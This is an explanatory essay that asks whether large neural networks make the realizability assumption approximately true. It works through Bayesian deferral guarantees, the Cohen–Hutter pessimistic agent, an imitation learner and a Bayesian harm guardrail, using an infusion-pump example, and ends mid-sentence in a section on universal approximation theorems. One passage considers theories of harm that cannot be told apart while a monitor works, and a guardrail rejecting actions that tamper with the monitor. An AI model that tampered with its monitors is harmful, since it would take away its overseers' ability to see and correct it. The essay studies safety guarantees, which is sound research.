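# Whether overparameterized neural networks make realizability approximately true

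## The assumption, and why large networks seem to satisfy it

Realizability is the assumption, in machine learning theory, that the truth a learner is trying to find is one of the hypotheses it considers. Most proofs that an AI agent will act safely because it asks a human when unsure depend on this assumption. Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, which have no written list of hypotheses. But a very large network can represent an enormous range of functions, so it seems that the truth, or something close to it, must be among them. If so, the proofs would carry over to neural agents with little loss.

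### Agents that ask a mentor

An agent is a program that takes in observations, chooses actions and often receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Many agents learn by trial and error, which works badly when a single error can't be undone. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the standard example. In one possible world, a certain first move leads to the lowest possible loss forever, and the alternative leads to the highest. In another possible world, the two moves have the opposite effects. No policy does well in both worlds, and an agent that tries a move to find out which world it is in can't undo the result. Learning theorists call such a move a trap.

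An agent can avoid traps by asking a mentor, either a human or a policy that people already trust, to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers many hypotheses about its environment and plans for the worst case among the most probable ones. It defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better or when the worst case offers no reward. They proved that the agent comes to match the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, and that with enough pessimism it probably never causes a new kind of event on its own. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a related agent that only imitates. It keeps several models of the mentor, takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks the mentor with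 the remaining probability.

The later checks use an invented case in which a neural network controls an infusion pump that drips a drug into a patient's vein. Every few minutes, the network reads the patient's vital signs, laboratory values and past doses, and either sets the rate itself or asks a clinician to set it. Over its service it makes one million decisions. A hundred pumps, each adjusted every five minutes, would reach that number in about five weeks. Most of the decisions are routine, but a few, involving an unusual patient or a failing sensor, could be fatal. The hospital wants to know whether a theorem about agents that defer to a mentor covers this network.

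### What realizability says

Past data alone do not constrain the next observation. A patient's blood pressure may hold steady through a thousand doses and collapse after the next. To prove a guarantee about future observations, we therefore have to use a set of hypotheses to specify the possible worlds in which it holds.

For Cohen and Hutter's agent each hypothesis is a world-model, a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action. The agent starts with a prior: a weight $w(\nu)$ for each world-model $\nu$, with all the weights adding up to one. After a history $h$ it holds a posterior, which it gets from Bayes' rule:

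$$w(\nu \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\nu) \prod_{k} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k)$$

Here $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward at step $k$, and $h_{<k}$ is everything before that step. A model gains weight when it gave a higher probability than the other models to what happened next. The rule only multiplies weights, so a model with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the data, and an agent cannot learn the true model if its prior leaves that model out.

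Realizability is the assumption that the prior gives positive weight to the true environment or, for the imitator, to the mentor's true policy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Anyone who heeds the most worried member will never underestimate the danger. If no member is right, even the most worried may underestimate it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI safety, made the general point on the podcast AXRP (episode 14, 2022): special cases aside, a Bayesian learner has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior.

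Cohen and Hutter suggest taking every world-model that a program can, in a weak sense, compute, and they call the realizability assumption "innocuous" for a class that large. In a toy example by Cohen and colleagues, the assumption is true by construction. An imitator stands in for a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and every model of the agent is a list of twelve probabilities, each one third, two thirds or one. The real travel agent is one of the resulting 3¹² (about half a million) models, whereas a hospital has no such list for its clinicians. Over 20 runs of 32,768 timesteps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times a run, roughly 4 percent of the recommendations it had to make, and no client ever quit.

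Other branches of learning theory phrase the assumption differently. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) requires the hypothesis space to be at least as expressive as the class of functions that might be true. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) relates it, in standard settings, to a distance: for some setting of the model's parameters, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is zero. KL divergence is the expected log-likelihood lost by predicting with one distribution when another is true:

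$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right]$$

Suppose that a pump rate causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure 2 percent of the time and a model puts the chance at 1 percent. The divergence is 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.0039 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. As Bengio and colleagues note, for a Bayesian with the truth among its hypotheses, each independent observation raises the log-odds of the truth against the wrong model by that amount on average. After a thousand such observations, the expected gain is 3.9 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 50.

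Requiring zero error is demanding, so the assumption is usually relaxed to approximate realizability, which requires only that some hypothesis lie within a stated error of the truth, in a stated measure of distance. The choice of measure matters. For example, the clinician might stop the drug whenever blood pressure falls below a fixed threshold. Common ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so none of them can stay close to a rule that jumps at every input. A tiny network with a steep enough ramp still agrees with the rule everywhere except in a thin band around the threshold, though for the pump that band is where the patient is about to get into trouble. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives a learning guarantee from closeness on all but a small share of inputs.

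A hypothesis class is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats misspecification as the usual condition of modern networks and realizability as a simple starting point for the mathematics.

### The capacity argument

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Gradient training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on some of the training examples. A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. The argument that such networks make realizability approximately true is as follows.

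1. Large networks can approximate any reasonable function.
2. So some setting of the weights is a near-correct model of the environment, or of the mentor.
3. A near-correct model is enough for the theorem.
4. The trained agent's beliefs give that model its due.
5. So the guarantee transfers to the neural agent.

Premise 1 rests on the universal approximation theorems. The argument for premise 2 comes from practice. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) observes that the success of networks suggests they approximate well the functions people want to learn. It proposes formalizing this as the condition that the distance from the target to the nearest network with $n$ parameters is at most $Mn^{-r}$, for some constants $M$ and $r$. With $r$ = ½, a hundred times as many parameters cuts the bound on the error tenfold. The condition is a conjecture about which functions occur in the world, and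 nobody knows the value of $r$ for a patient's physiology.

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) recommends a class of neural networks as a "safe-choice" for making realizability hold. It acknowledges that its exploration method becomes inefficient with such a large class, and the scalable substitutes it suggests lack theoretical guarantees.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online companion post to the imitation theorem paper, contains a version of premise 2. A model of the whole world would have to include the computer that runs it, which is awkward, but an imitator only has to model the demonstrator, and it "can just be bigger than the demonstrator". According to the post, even a world-model need only describe the world outside the computer on the condition that the computer's walls hold.

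Premise 4 needs more explanation because a trained network has no list of weighted hypotheses, only one setting of its parameters, which gives one answer. Engineers who want something like a posterior often train several networks separately on the same task, called a deep ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. A stronger hypothesis, stated in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), is that training itself draws a network at random from the Bayesian posterior, with a prior that reflects initialization and regularization. If this were true, training would produce near-correct models in proportion to their posterior weight, and a large enough ensemble would approximate the whole posterior.

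The most ambitious support comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering AI that has no goals of its own and that nobody has yet built at scale. The AI would consider theories of any length, giving exponentially less prior weight to longer ones. The proposal is to train a network on an objective whose unique optimum is the correct Bayesian probability, so that more computing power brings the network's answers closer to that probability.

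### Fitting the data, containing the truth, finding it

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together three claims:

- the network can fit its training data;
- the network class, meaning all the functions one gets by varying the weights, contains a good model of the environment;
- the trained network is that model.

An overparameterized network can, by definition, fit its training data. If the pump's network trains on 50,000 recorded doses and reproduces every one, that does not show that its class contains a good model of the patients. In general, no finite sample could show this. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves it using a class with a single hypothesis, which gives every yes-or-no label a probability of one half. The hypothesis is exactly right if each label is a new coin flip every time, but badly wrong if each input has a fixed label that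 was drawn at random beforehand. When there are enough possible inputs, hardly any appears twice in the sample, so a learner cannot tell the two cases apart.

Even if the class contains a good model, training may not find it. According to *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), an algorithm that outputs hypotheses from some class can succeed only if that class at least weakly approximates the target. This condition is necessary for learning but not sufficient. Suppose the 50,000 records include no patient with kidney failure. Two settings of the weights can then agree on every recorded dose but disagree about such patients, and nothing in the records would steer gradient training toward the better one. Premises 1 and 2 concern what the class contains, whereas Premise 4 requires that the trained agent has found the good model, or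 at least has not ruled it out.

### The reply

A critic can accept most of premises 1 and 2. The dispute is over whether approximate realizability is enough and what the trained agent believes.

The theorems assume that the prior gives positive weight to the exact truth, and a class that contains only close approximations does not meet that condition. Bengio and colleagues confirm that, for independent observations, the posterior in such a class concentrates on the theories with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. But KL divergence is an average over the data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a function can approximate its target well on average and still behave poorly in regions of negligible probability. A model of the pump that errs on one decision in ten thousand errs on a hundred in a million, and those hundred may be the ones that matter. Sequential decisions make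 this worse, because a slightly wrong dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main reason to assume realizability in reinforcement learning with large state spaces is to control such growing errors. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems.

Premise 4 looks even weaker. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* says the hypothesis that training samples from the posterior is probably false for real networks. One training method satisfies it in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts its proposal with ordinary training, under which a learner does just as well by placing all its belief in one of many explanations that fit equally well. It also acknowledges that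 its proposed network would fall short of the optimum in practice. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* compared the search for a neural network to a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Another replied that such algorithms can probably consider several, and suggested training an ensemble of networks from random starting points. Experiments would have to show whether the networks in that ensemble differ in the right places.

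Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, so we can largely settle it by proof. Premise 4 depends on the particular network, its data and its training, so a check on one pump may not hold for another.

| Premise | Check | The question for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| All | What the theorem requires | Which truth must the prior include: the patients' responses, the clinician's policy, or both? |
| 1 and 2 | Whether the network class contains a near-correct model | Does any setting of the weights predict well in every situation the pump will meet? |
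| 3 | How near is near enough | How much error per decision can a million decisions bear? |
| 3 | Whether another guarantee tolerates a wrong class | Is there a theorem that does without the exact truth, and what does it promise instead? |
| 3 and 4 | What a larger class costs | How little prior weight does the good model get, and how many more questions must the clinician answer? |
| 4 | Whether gradient training reaches the good model | Does training end near it, or at some other network that fits? |
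| 4 | Whether the data decide between models that fit | Do the records cover the patients on whom those models disagree? |
| 4 | Whether the ensemble or approximate posterior keeps the right alternatives | Does at least one member foresee the harm? |
| 5 | How the finished agent behaves | Does it ask the clinician when it should? |

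## What the Bayesian deferral guarantees require

The pessimistic agent and the imitator each have their own theorems, and Bengio and colleagues prove related bounds for a system that screens another agent's actions. The guarantees differ, but their safety proofs all use the same fact about Bayes' rule, which applies only under realizability.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

Suppose the true world-model $\mu$ has prior weight $w(\mu)$. Data from the real world can still count against it for a while, since a run of unusual patients may look more typical of some wrong model. Such bad luck has a limit. For any $c > 1$,

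$$P\left[\,w(\mu \mid h) \text{ ever falls to } w(\mu)/c \text{ or below}\,\right] \le \frac{1}{c}$$

The proof looks at the reciprocal of the truth's weight. When an observation $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\mu$ by $\mu(x)$ and divides it by the probability that all the models together, weighted by belief, gave to $x$. If we average the new reciprocal over the observations that the real world produces, the factors $\mu(x)$ cancel:

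$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h, x)}\right] = \sum_{x:\,\mu(x)>0} \mu(x)\,\frac{\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(x)}{w(\mu \mid h)\,\mu(x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h)}$$

So the reciprocal of the truth's weight never rises on average. Cohen and Hutter compare it to a share price. If the price does not rise on average, nobody can expect to profit by buying now and selling once it has risen $c$-fold, so the probability of a $c$-fold rise is at most $1/c$. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, taking $c = 100$ shows that its weight stays above one in a hundred million forever with a probability of at least 99 percent. If its prior weight is zero, the reciprocal is infinite from the start, and the argument gives no bound.

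### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps two posteriors, one over world-models and one over models of the mentor. At each step it sorts the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case in this top set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$:

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

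Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average if $\nu$ were true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The maximum is the agent's pessimistic value.

Suppose the pump has three world-models, with posterior weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Under these models, doubling the drug rate is worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0, and holding it steady is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.95, the top set contains only the two most probable models. The worst case is 0.7 for doubling and 0.6 for holding, so the agent favours doubling. With $\beta$ = 0.98, the third model enters the set. The worst case falls to 0 for doubling and 0.5 for holding, so the agent favours holding.

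To decide whether to ask the clinician, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors and computes the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world. It asks the clinician when $X$ exceeds the pessimistic value $Y$ by more than a random positive amount $Z$. For example, if $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, $X$ = 0.75 and $Y$ = 0.5, the agent asks with a probability of one in eight. It also asks whenever $Y$ = 0, meaning that every policy might earn nothing. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition and assume that real rewards always stay above some positive floor, which ensures that it occurs only finitely often.

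If the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, then with probability 1, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The proof relies on a lemma that all the models in the top set eventually make true predictions about what will happen under the agent's behaviour. Any world-model whose predictions don't converge to the truth loses its weight. The proof of the lemma uses the truth's positive weight throughout.

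Both results concern the limit of infinitely many steps, so the hospital cannot use them to calculate how often the clinician must answer during a million decisions. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps rule out the usual finite guarantee, which bounds how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy.

### The disaster twin

The safety theorem does have a number in it. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as giving a full dose to a patient with failing kidneys. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never brings about the first occurrence of $E$ by its own choice, with a probability of at least

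$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even know that $E$ is dangerous. The proof uses a hypothetical environment, $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

1. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the truth give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore changes both weights by the same factor, and the twin's weight remains $c_E$ times the truth's.
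2. The truth's weight probably never falls far below its prior value, so the twin's weight doesn't either.
3. All the models outside the top set together have a weight below $1-\beta$. If the twin's weight is larger than that, the twin must be inside.
4. With the twin inside, any policy whose next action brings about $E$ has a worst case of zero. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none has, the zero condition hands the decision to the mentor.

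The argument fails only if the twin's weight drops to $1-\beta$ or less. The inequality for the truth's weight, with $c = c_E w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$, bounds the probability of this happening by $1/c$, the fraction in the theorem.

Suppose the true model of the patients has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and the twin has a thousandth of that. To bring the failure bound down to 1 percent, $(1-\beta)/10^{-9}$ must equal 0.01, so $1-\beta$ must be 10⁻¹¹. The agent then has to plan for the worst case among models that cover 99.999999999 percent of its belief. With $\beta$ = 0.95, the failure bound is fifty million, which guarantees nothing. A $\beta$ this close to 1 also makes the agent very cautious. Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent will act on a pattern in its data if a reasonable observer could be more than 99 percent confident that the pattern is real. By the same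 reasoning, the pump's network might need 99.999999999 percent confidence before it departed from what the clinician does.

A ratio of one thousandth is also generous. The twin's prior weight is $c_E w(\mu)$, which depends on how hard the event is to describe. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, a ratio of one thousandth allows about ten bits for the code that detects $E$ and switches off the reward. If that code takes 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, $c_E$ is 8 × 10⁻³¹ and $1-\beta$ must be about 8 × 10⁻³⁹.

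Each kind of harm needs its own twin. If there are a hundred kinds of harm and each twin has weight 10⁻⁹, the failure probabilities may add up, so keeping their sum to 1 percent requires $1-\beta = 10^{-13}$.

### What the class must contain

The class of world-models must therefore contain the truth and, for every harm that matters, a twin. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter use all the world-models that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The twin's program runs the program for $\mu$ and checks at each step whether $E$ has happened. They choose the limits so that adding this check to an allowed program gives another allowed program, as long as the check uses little enough time and memory. They note that any class works if adding the check to a model in the class always gives another model in the class.

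Networks of a fixed size may not have this property. If a network needs all its units to predict the patients, it may have none left to detect $E$ and change its predictions. The capacity argument would have to cover the twins too, but it usually covers only the truth.

The safety proof also works with the twin alone, because the twin's predictions are exactly right until $E$ happens, so the inequality for the truth's weight also applies to the twin's. This hardly helps the hospital, because the twin must then match the real patients perfectly until $E$ happens. If it were only approximately right, each observation could reduce its weight relative to better models, and the weight could dwindle over a million decisions.

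The guarantee's usefulness also depends on how the event is defined. In the theorem, an event is a property of the history so far plus the action the agent is about to take. If the hospital defined $E$ as "the patient has died", every action after the death would count as $E$, and the agent would satisfy the theorem by calling the clinician then. The hospital has to define $E$ as an action that leads to the death.

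The theorem also covers only the first occurrence. If the clinician once gives a full dose to a patient with failing kidneys, real rewards continue, contrary to the twin's prediction, and the twin's weight drops to zero. From then on, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing the same. Copying the clinician is reasonable if there was a good reason for the dose, but dangerous if the patient was just lucky. This problem does not arise for actions that the clinician would never take. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever taking such an action goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1, if a program within the limits can identify those actions.

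The agent still doesn't copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. No matter how high $\beta$ is, the agent's share of heads eventually stays above one half by a fixed margin, so a statistical test will distinguish the agent from the mentor.

### The imitator

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe needs no model of the patients, because its hypotheses are policies that the clinician might be following. It updates the policies' weights only when the clinician acts. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and considers every policy whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the policies ranked at or above it. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more policies, but at most $1/\alpha$.

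The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in this top set assigns it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose the set contains two policies. One holds the drug rate with probability 0.9 and lowers it with probability 0.1, and the other holds it with probability 0.6 and lowers it with probability 0.4. The imitator then holds the rate with probability 0.6, lowers it with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. As long as the clinician's true policy $\pi^d$ is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely than the clinician to take a given action on its own.

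Theorem 2 bounds the probability that $\pi^d$ stays there. By the same argument about reciprocals, it never leaves the top set with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

No twin is necessary. If $\pi^d$ has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, a failure bound of 1 percent requires $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁸.

Theorem 1 limits the asking. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Then

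$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

The sum of $\theta_t^3$ can be finite only if $\theta_t$, the probability that the imitator asks the clinician at decision $t$, shrinks toward zero. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often, though it may never stop. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would have a finite sum, and the clinician would still answer about 2,000 questions in the first million decisions. The cube appears because the imitator sees the clinician's choice only when it asks, so a bound on squared disagreement among the models is multiplied by another factor of $\theta_t$.

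Theorem 5 concerns bad events over a whole stretch of time. Let $p$ be the probability of a bad event within $t$ steps if the clinician makes every decision. Let $q$ be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and $\pi^d$ in the top set throughout. Writing $s$ for the right-hand side of Theorem 1, the proof shows that

$$q \le p\,\exp\left[\left(\frac{t^2 s}{q}\right)^{1/3}\right]$$

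Theorem 5 turns this into an explicit upper limit on $q$. The limit falls very slowly as $p$ falls, roughly as a power of $\log(1/p)$.

The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the clinician may respond differently depending on who chose the earlier actions. A ward would violate it if nurses watched patients more closely after the network had set the dose, or if the clinician grew careless from being asked so rarely. The clinician's policy must also depend only on the history the network sees. A clinician who notices at the bedside that a patient looks pale, and acts on it, would violate this condition because the network doesn't have that information.

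### The experiment and the bounds

The experiment with the travel agent and three fussy clients gives us numbers for these theorems. It uses 3¹² = 531,441 models and an $\alpha$ of 10⁻¹⁴. Cohen and colleagues report the posterior weights from one run after 1,000 steps. For two of the clients' preferences, the weights are exactly the likelihoods of 44 consecutive "true" answers under the three possible probabilities, which is what a uniform prior would give. The true model therefore started with a weight of 1/531,441.

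In this case, Theorem 2 implies that the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most 531,441 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about five in a billion.

Theorem 1's bound is too loose to be useful here. The travel agent has 17 possible actions, so the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12), or about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. Each cubed probability is at most one, so the sum over the experiment's 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The imitator actually asked 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run.

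We can roughly explain that number without the theorem. Suppose a rival model is wrong about one preference, giving "true" a probability of two thirds when it is really one third. Each answer from the travel agent either doubles or halves the odds against the rival. To push the rival's weight below 10⁻¹⁴, the answers against it must outnumber those in its favour by about 47, since 2⁴⁷ is a little over 10¹⁴. Two answers in three go against it, so this takes about 140 questions. Three clients, each with at least one such preference, would take about 420 questions in total, and somewhat more if several preferences must be settled. By this reasoning, cutting $\alpha$ from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ would only double the number of questions, while the bound in Theorem 1 would grow by a factor of 10⁴².

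In the meantime, the imitator is cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the most probable model gave a particular recommendation for the second client a probability of 2/9. Another model still in the top set gave it 1/9, so the imitator made that recommendation on its own with a probability of only 1/9.

In the experiment, Theorem 5 limits only events that could never happen with the travel agent in charge. Its limit on $q$ falls below one only when $p$ is smaller than $\exp[-(t^2 s)^{1/3}]$, which is about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$, but every sequence of events that the travel agent could produce in 32,768 steps has a probability of at least about $e^{-235{,}000}$. While the true model stays in the top set, the imitator can't produce the impossible events either, because it uses the minimum probability over that set and their probability under the true model is zero. For example, the imitator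 almost certainly never fails clients who insist on a feature every time and quit at the first failure.

The same limitation would matter to the hospital. As long as $\pi^d$ stays in the top set, the imitator will not give an overdose that the clinician would never give. But Theorem 5 provides no useful bound at numbers like these if the clinician would give that overdose by mistake once in a billion decisions.

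The experiment shows that the algorithm can do far better than its bound when realizability holds and each question is informative. It does not test cases where either condition fails.

### Screening actions for harm

Bengio and colleagues start from a different design. Some other system proposes an action, and a Bayesian guardrail estimates the probability that the action causes harm and rejects it if the estimate is too high. The hypotheses are theories of the world, each of which gives a probability of harm in any situation. The guardrail uses the same kind of top set as the imitator. If the true theory has prior weight $P(\tau^*)$ and $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action,

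$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \text{top set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

A hospital could use this as a deferral rule by sending rejected doses to the clinician. With a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and a $\delta$ of 1 percent, $\alpha$ must be just below 10⁻⁸, and the top set could hold about a hundred million theories. According to Bengio and colleagues, approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

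A simpler rule applies when observations are independent. Each theory's posterior weight is multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts, and the rule uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. After enough data, that prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof does not establish how much data is enough. A pump's records are not independent, since each dose affects the next reading.

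The guarantee covers harm as the true theory defines it, which is not always what the records show. Suppose one theory predicts that a patient's blood pressure collapses and another predicts that the monitor records a collapse. The theories agree while the monitor works, so the data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough $\alpha$ the top set probably contains both until the monitor first fails. If the true theory also counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can reject an action that would do so.

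The guardrails were tested on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes, killing the agent, when a payout is too high. The payouts depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and the agent starts with equal belief in each of the 1,024 possible strings. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, guardrails with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, they rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

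The bound here is informative only when $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. With larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the danger much more often than the bound requires, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was one half, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated that chance. A hospital that counted only how often its estimates were too high could miss this failure.

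### Which truth the prior must include

The answer for the pump depends on the guarantee. The settings below assume a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ for the true hypothesis and a failure bound of 1 percent.

| Guarantee | What needs positive prior weight | Setting required |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent: matches the clinician and asks ever less | The patients' responses and the clinician's policy | None, but the result holds only in the limit |
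| Pessimistic agent: respects precedent | The patients' responses, and a twin for each harm | $1-\beta$ = 10⁻¹¹ if the twin has a thousandth of the truth's weight |
| Imitator: keeps the true policy in its top set | The clinician's policy, given the recorded history | $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁸ |
| Guardrail: never underestimates harm | The patients' responses, including harm | $\alpha$ just below 10⁻⁸ |

Every setting depends on a prior weight that the hospital doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the weight of the true policy, but say they have no general guidance for estimating that weight. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise the weight.

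What authors say about realizability depends on the class they have in mind, and the assumption is easiest to believe for agents that nobody can build. Cohen and Hutter call it innocuous for their very large class. But they accept that with so few assumptions they cannot ensure that anyone could compute the posterior, and they describe their agent as tractable only for very simple classes.

Cohen and colleagues are more doubtful, calling the realizability assumption infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They leave approximate realizability "out of our scope" and hope that others will relax the assumption. Bengio and colleagues suggest that theories covering only part of the world might one day remove the need for a single model that gets everything right, and they list this as an open problem.

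Cohen and colleagues offer only a conjecture for a class that comes close to the truth without containing it. They suggest that if the best approximation to the mentor in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator plausibly will rarely cause them too.

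## Checking whether the network class contains a near-correct model

Premise 1 of the capacity argument is that a large network can approximate any reasonable function. Premise 2 is that some setting of the network's weights is therefore a near-correct model of the patients or the clinician. Mathematicians have proved much of Premise 1, under conditions that the hospital can check against its own pump.

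### The universal approximation theorems

The simplest networks have one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds an offset, and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$, called the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function that tends to 0 at $-\infty$ and 1 at $+\infty$. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some such network $G$ satisfies $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the targets to all Borel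 measurable functions, which include functions with jumps and nearly any other function one could write down.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, apart from a mild condition on discontinuities, the only requirement on the activation function $\sigma$ is that it is not a polynomial. If $\sigma$ were a polynomial of degree three, any sum of units would also have degree at most three, no matter how many units were added. The ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, qualifies because it has a kink, so it is not a polynomial. The offsets $b_j$ also matter, because without them a network of sine units can only produce functions that satisfy $f(-x) = -f(x)$, so it can't approximate a cosine.

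These theorems require a continuous target and a compact domain, which for the pump is a closed box of possible readings. The measure of closeness is the largest error anywhere in the box. The number of units may depend on the target and on $\varepsilon$, and there is no upper limit on it or on the size of the weights.

A box of inputs can include every blood pressure a living patient could have, but a broken sensor might report −999. Far enough outside the box, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line in any given direction, regardless of the patient's condition. The hospital can send out-of-range readings to the clinician instead.

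A clinician's rule is discontinuous if it stops the drug at a fixed threshold. For such rules, Cybenko proved that a network can be accurate everywhere except on a set of small volume, but he notes that this does not control where the set lies. He then gives a better construction for a single closed region, such as the set of readings at which the drug must stop. The target equals 1 throughout the region and slopes down to 0 within a distance $\varepsilon$ outside it. A network that approximates this ramp to within one half will correctly classify every reading in the region and every reading at least $\varepsilon$ away from it. So a network exists that errs only by stopping the drug too early, at readings just outside the region, though training may not find it.

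### Building an approximation

With one input, we can construct the network by hand. Suppose $f$ is a function on $[0,1]$ that never changes faster than its input. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, divides the interval into $T$ equal pieces and joins the values of $f$ at the ends of the pieces with straight lines. The resulting zigzag is a ReLU network with $T$ units:

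$$\tilde f(x) = f(0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t \max\left(0,\, x - \tfrac{t}{T}\right)$$

Each unit is zero to the left of its breakpoint and rises steadily to the right of it. The weight $w_0$ is the slope of the first line segment, and every later $w_t$ is the change of slope at $t/T$. The error is at most $1/T$, so it is at most 0.1 with ten units and 0.001 with a thousand.

To handle several inputs, Leshno and colleagues first approximate the target by a sum of functions that each vary in only one direction, $f_i(a_i \cdot x)$. Each $f_i$ has a single input, so a construction like the one above can approximate it. They suspect that the first step, finding enough directions, is the harder one.

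Extra layers can make the construction much cheaper. Take a function $g$ that climbs from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Applying $g$ to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and so on. Yarotsky shows that if $g_s$ is $g$ applied $s$ times, then

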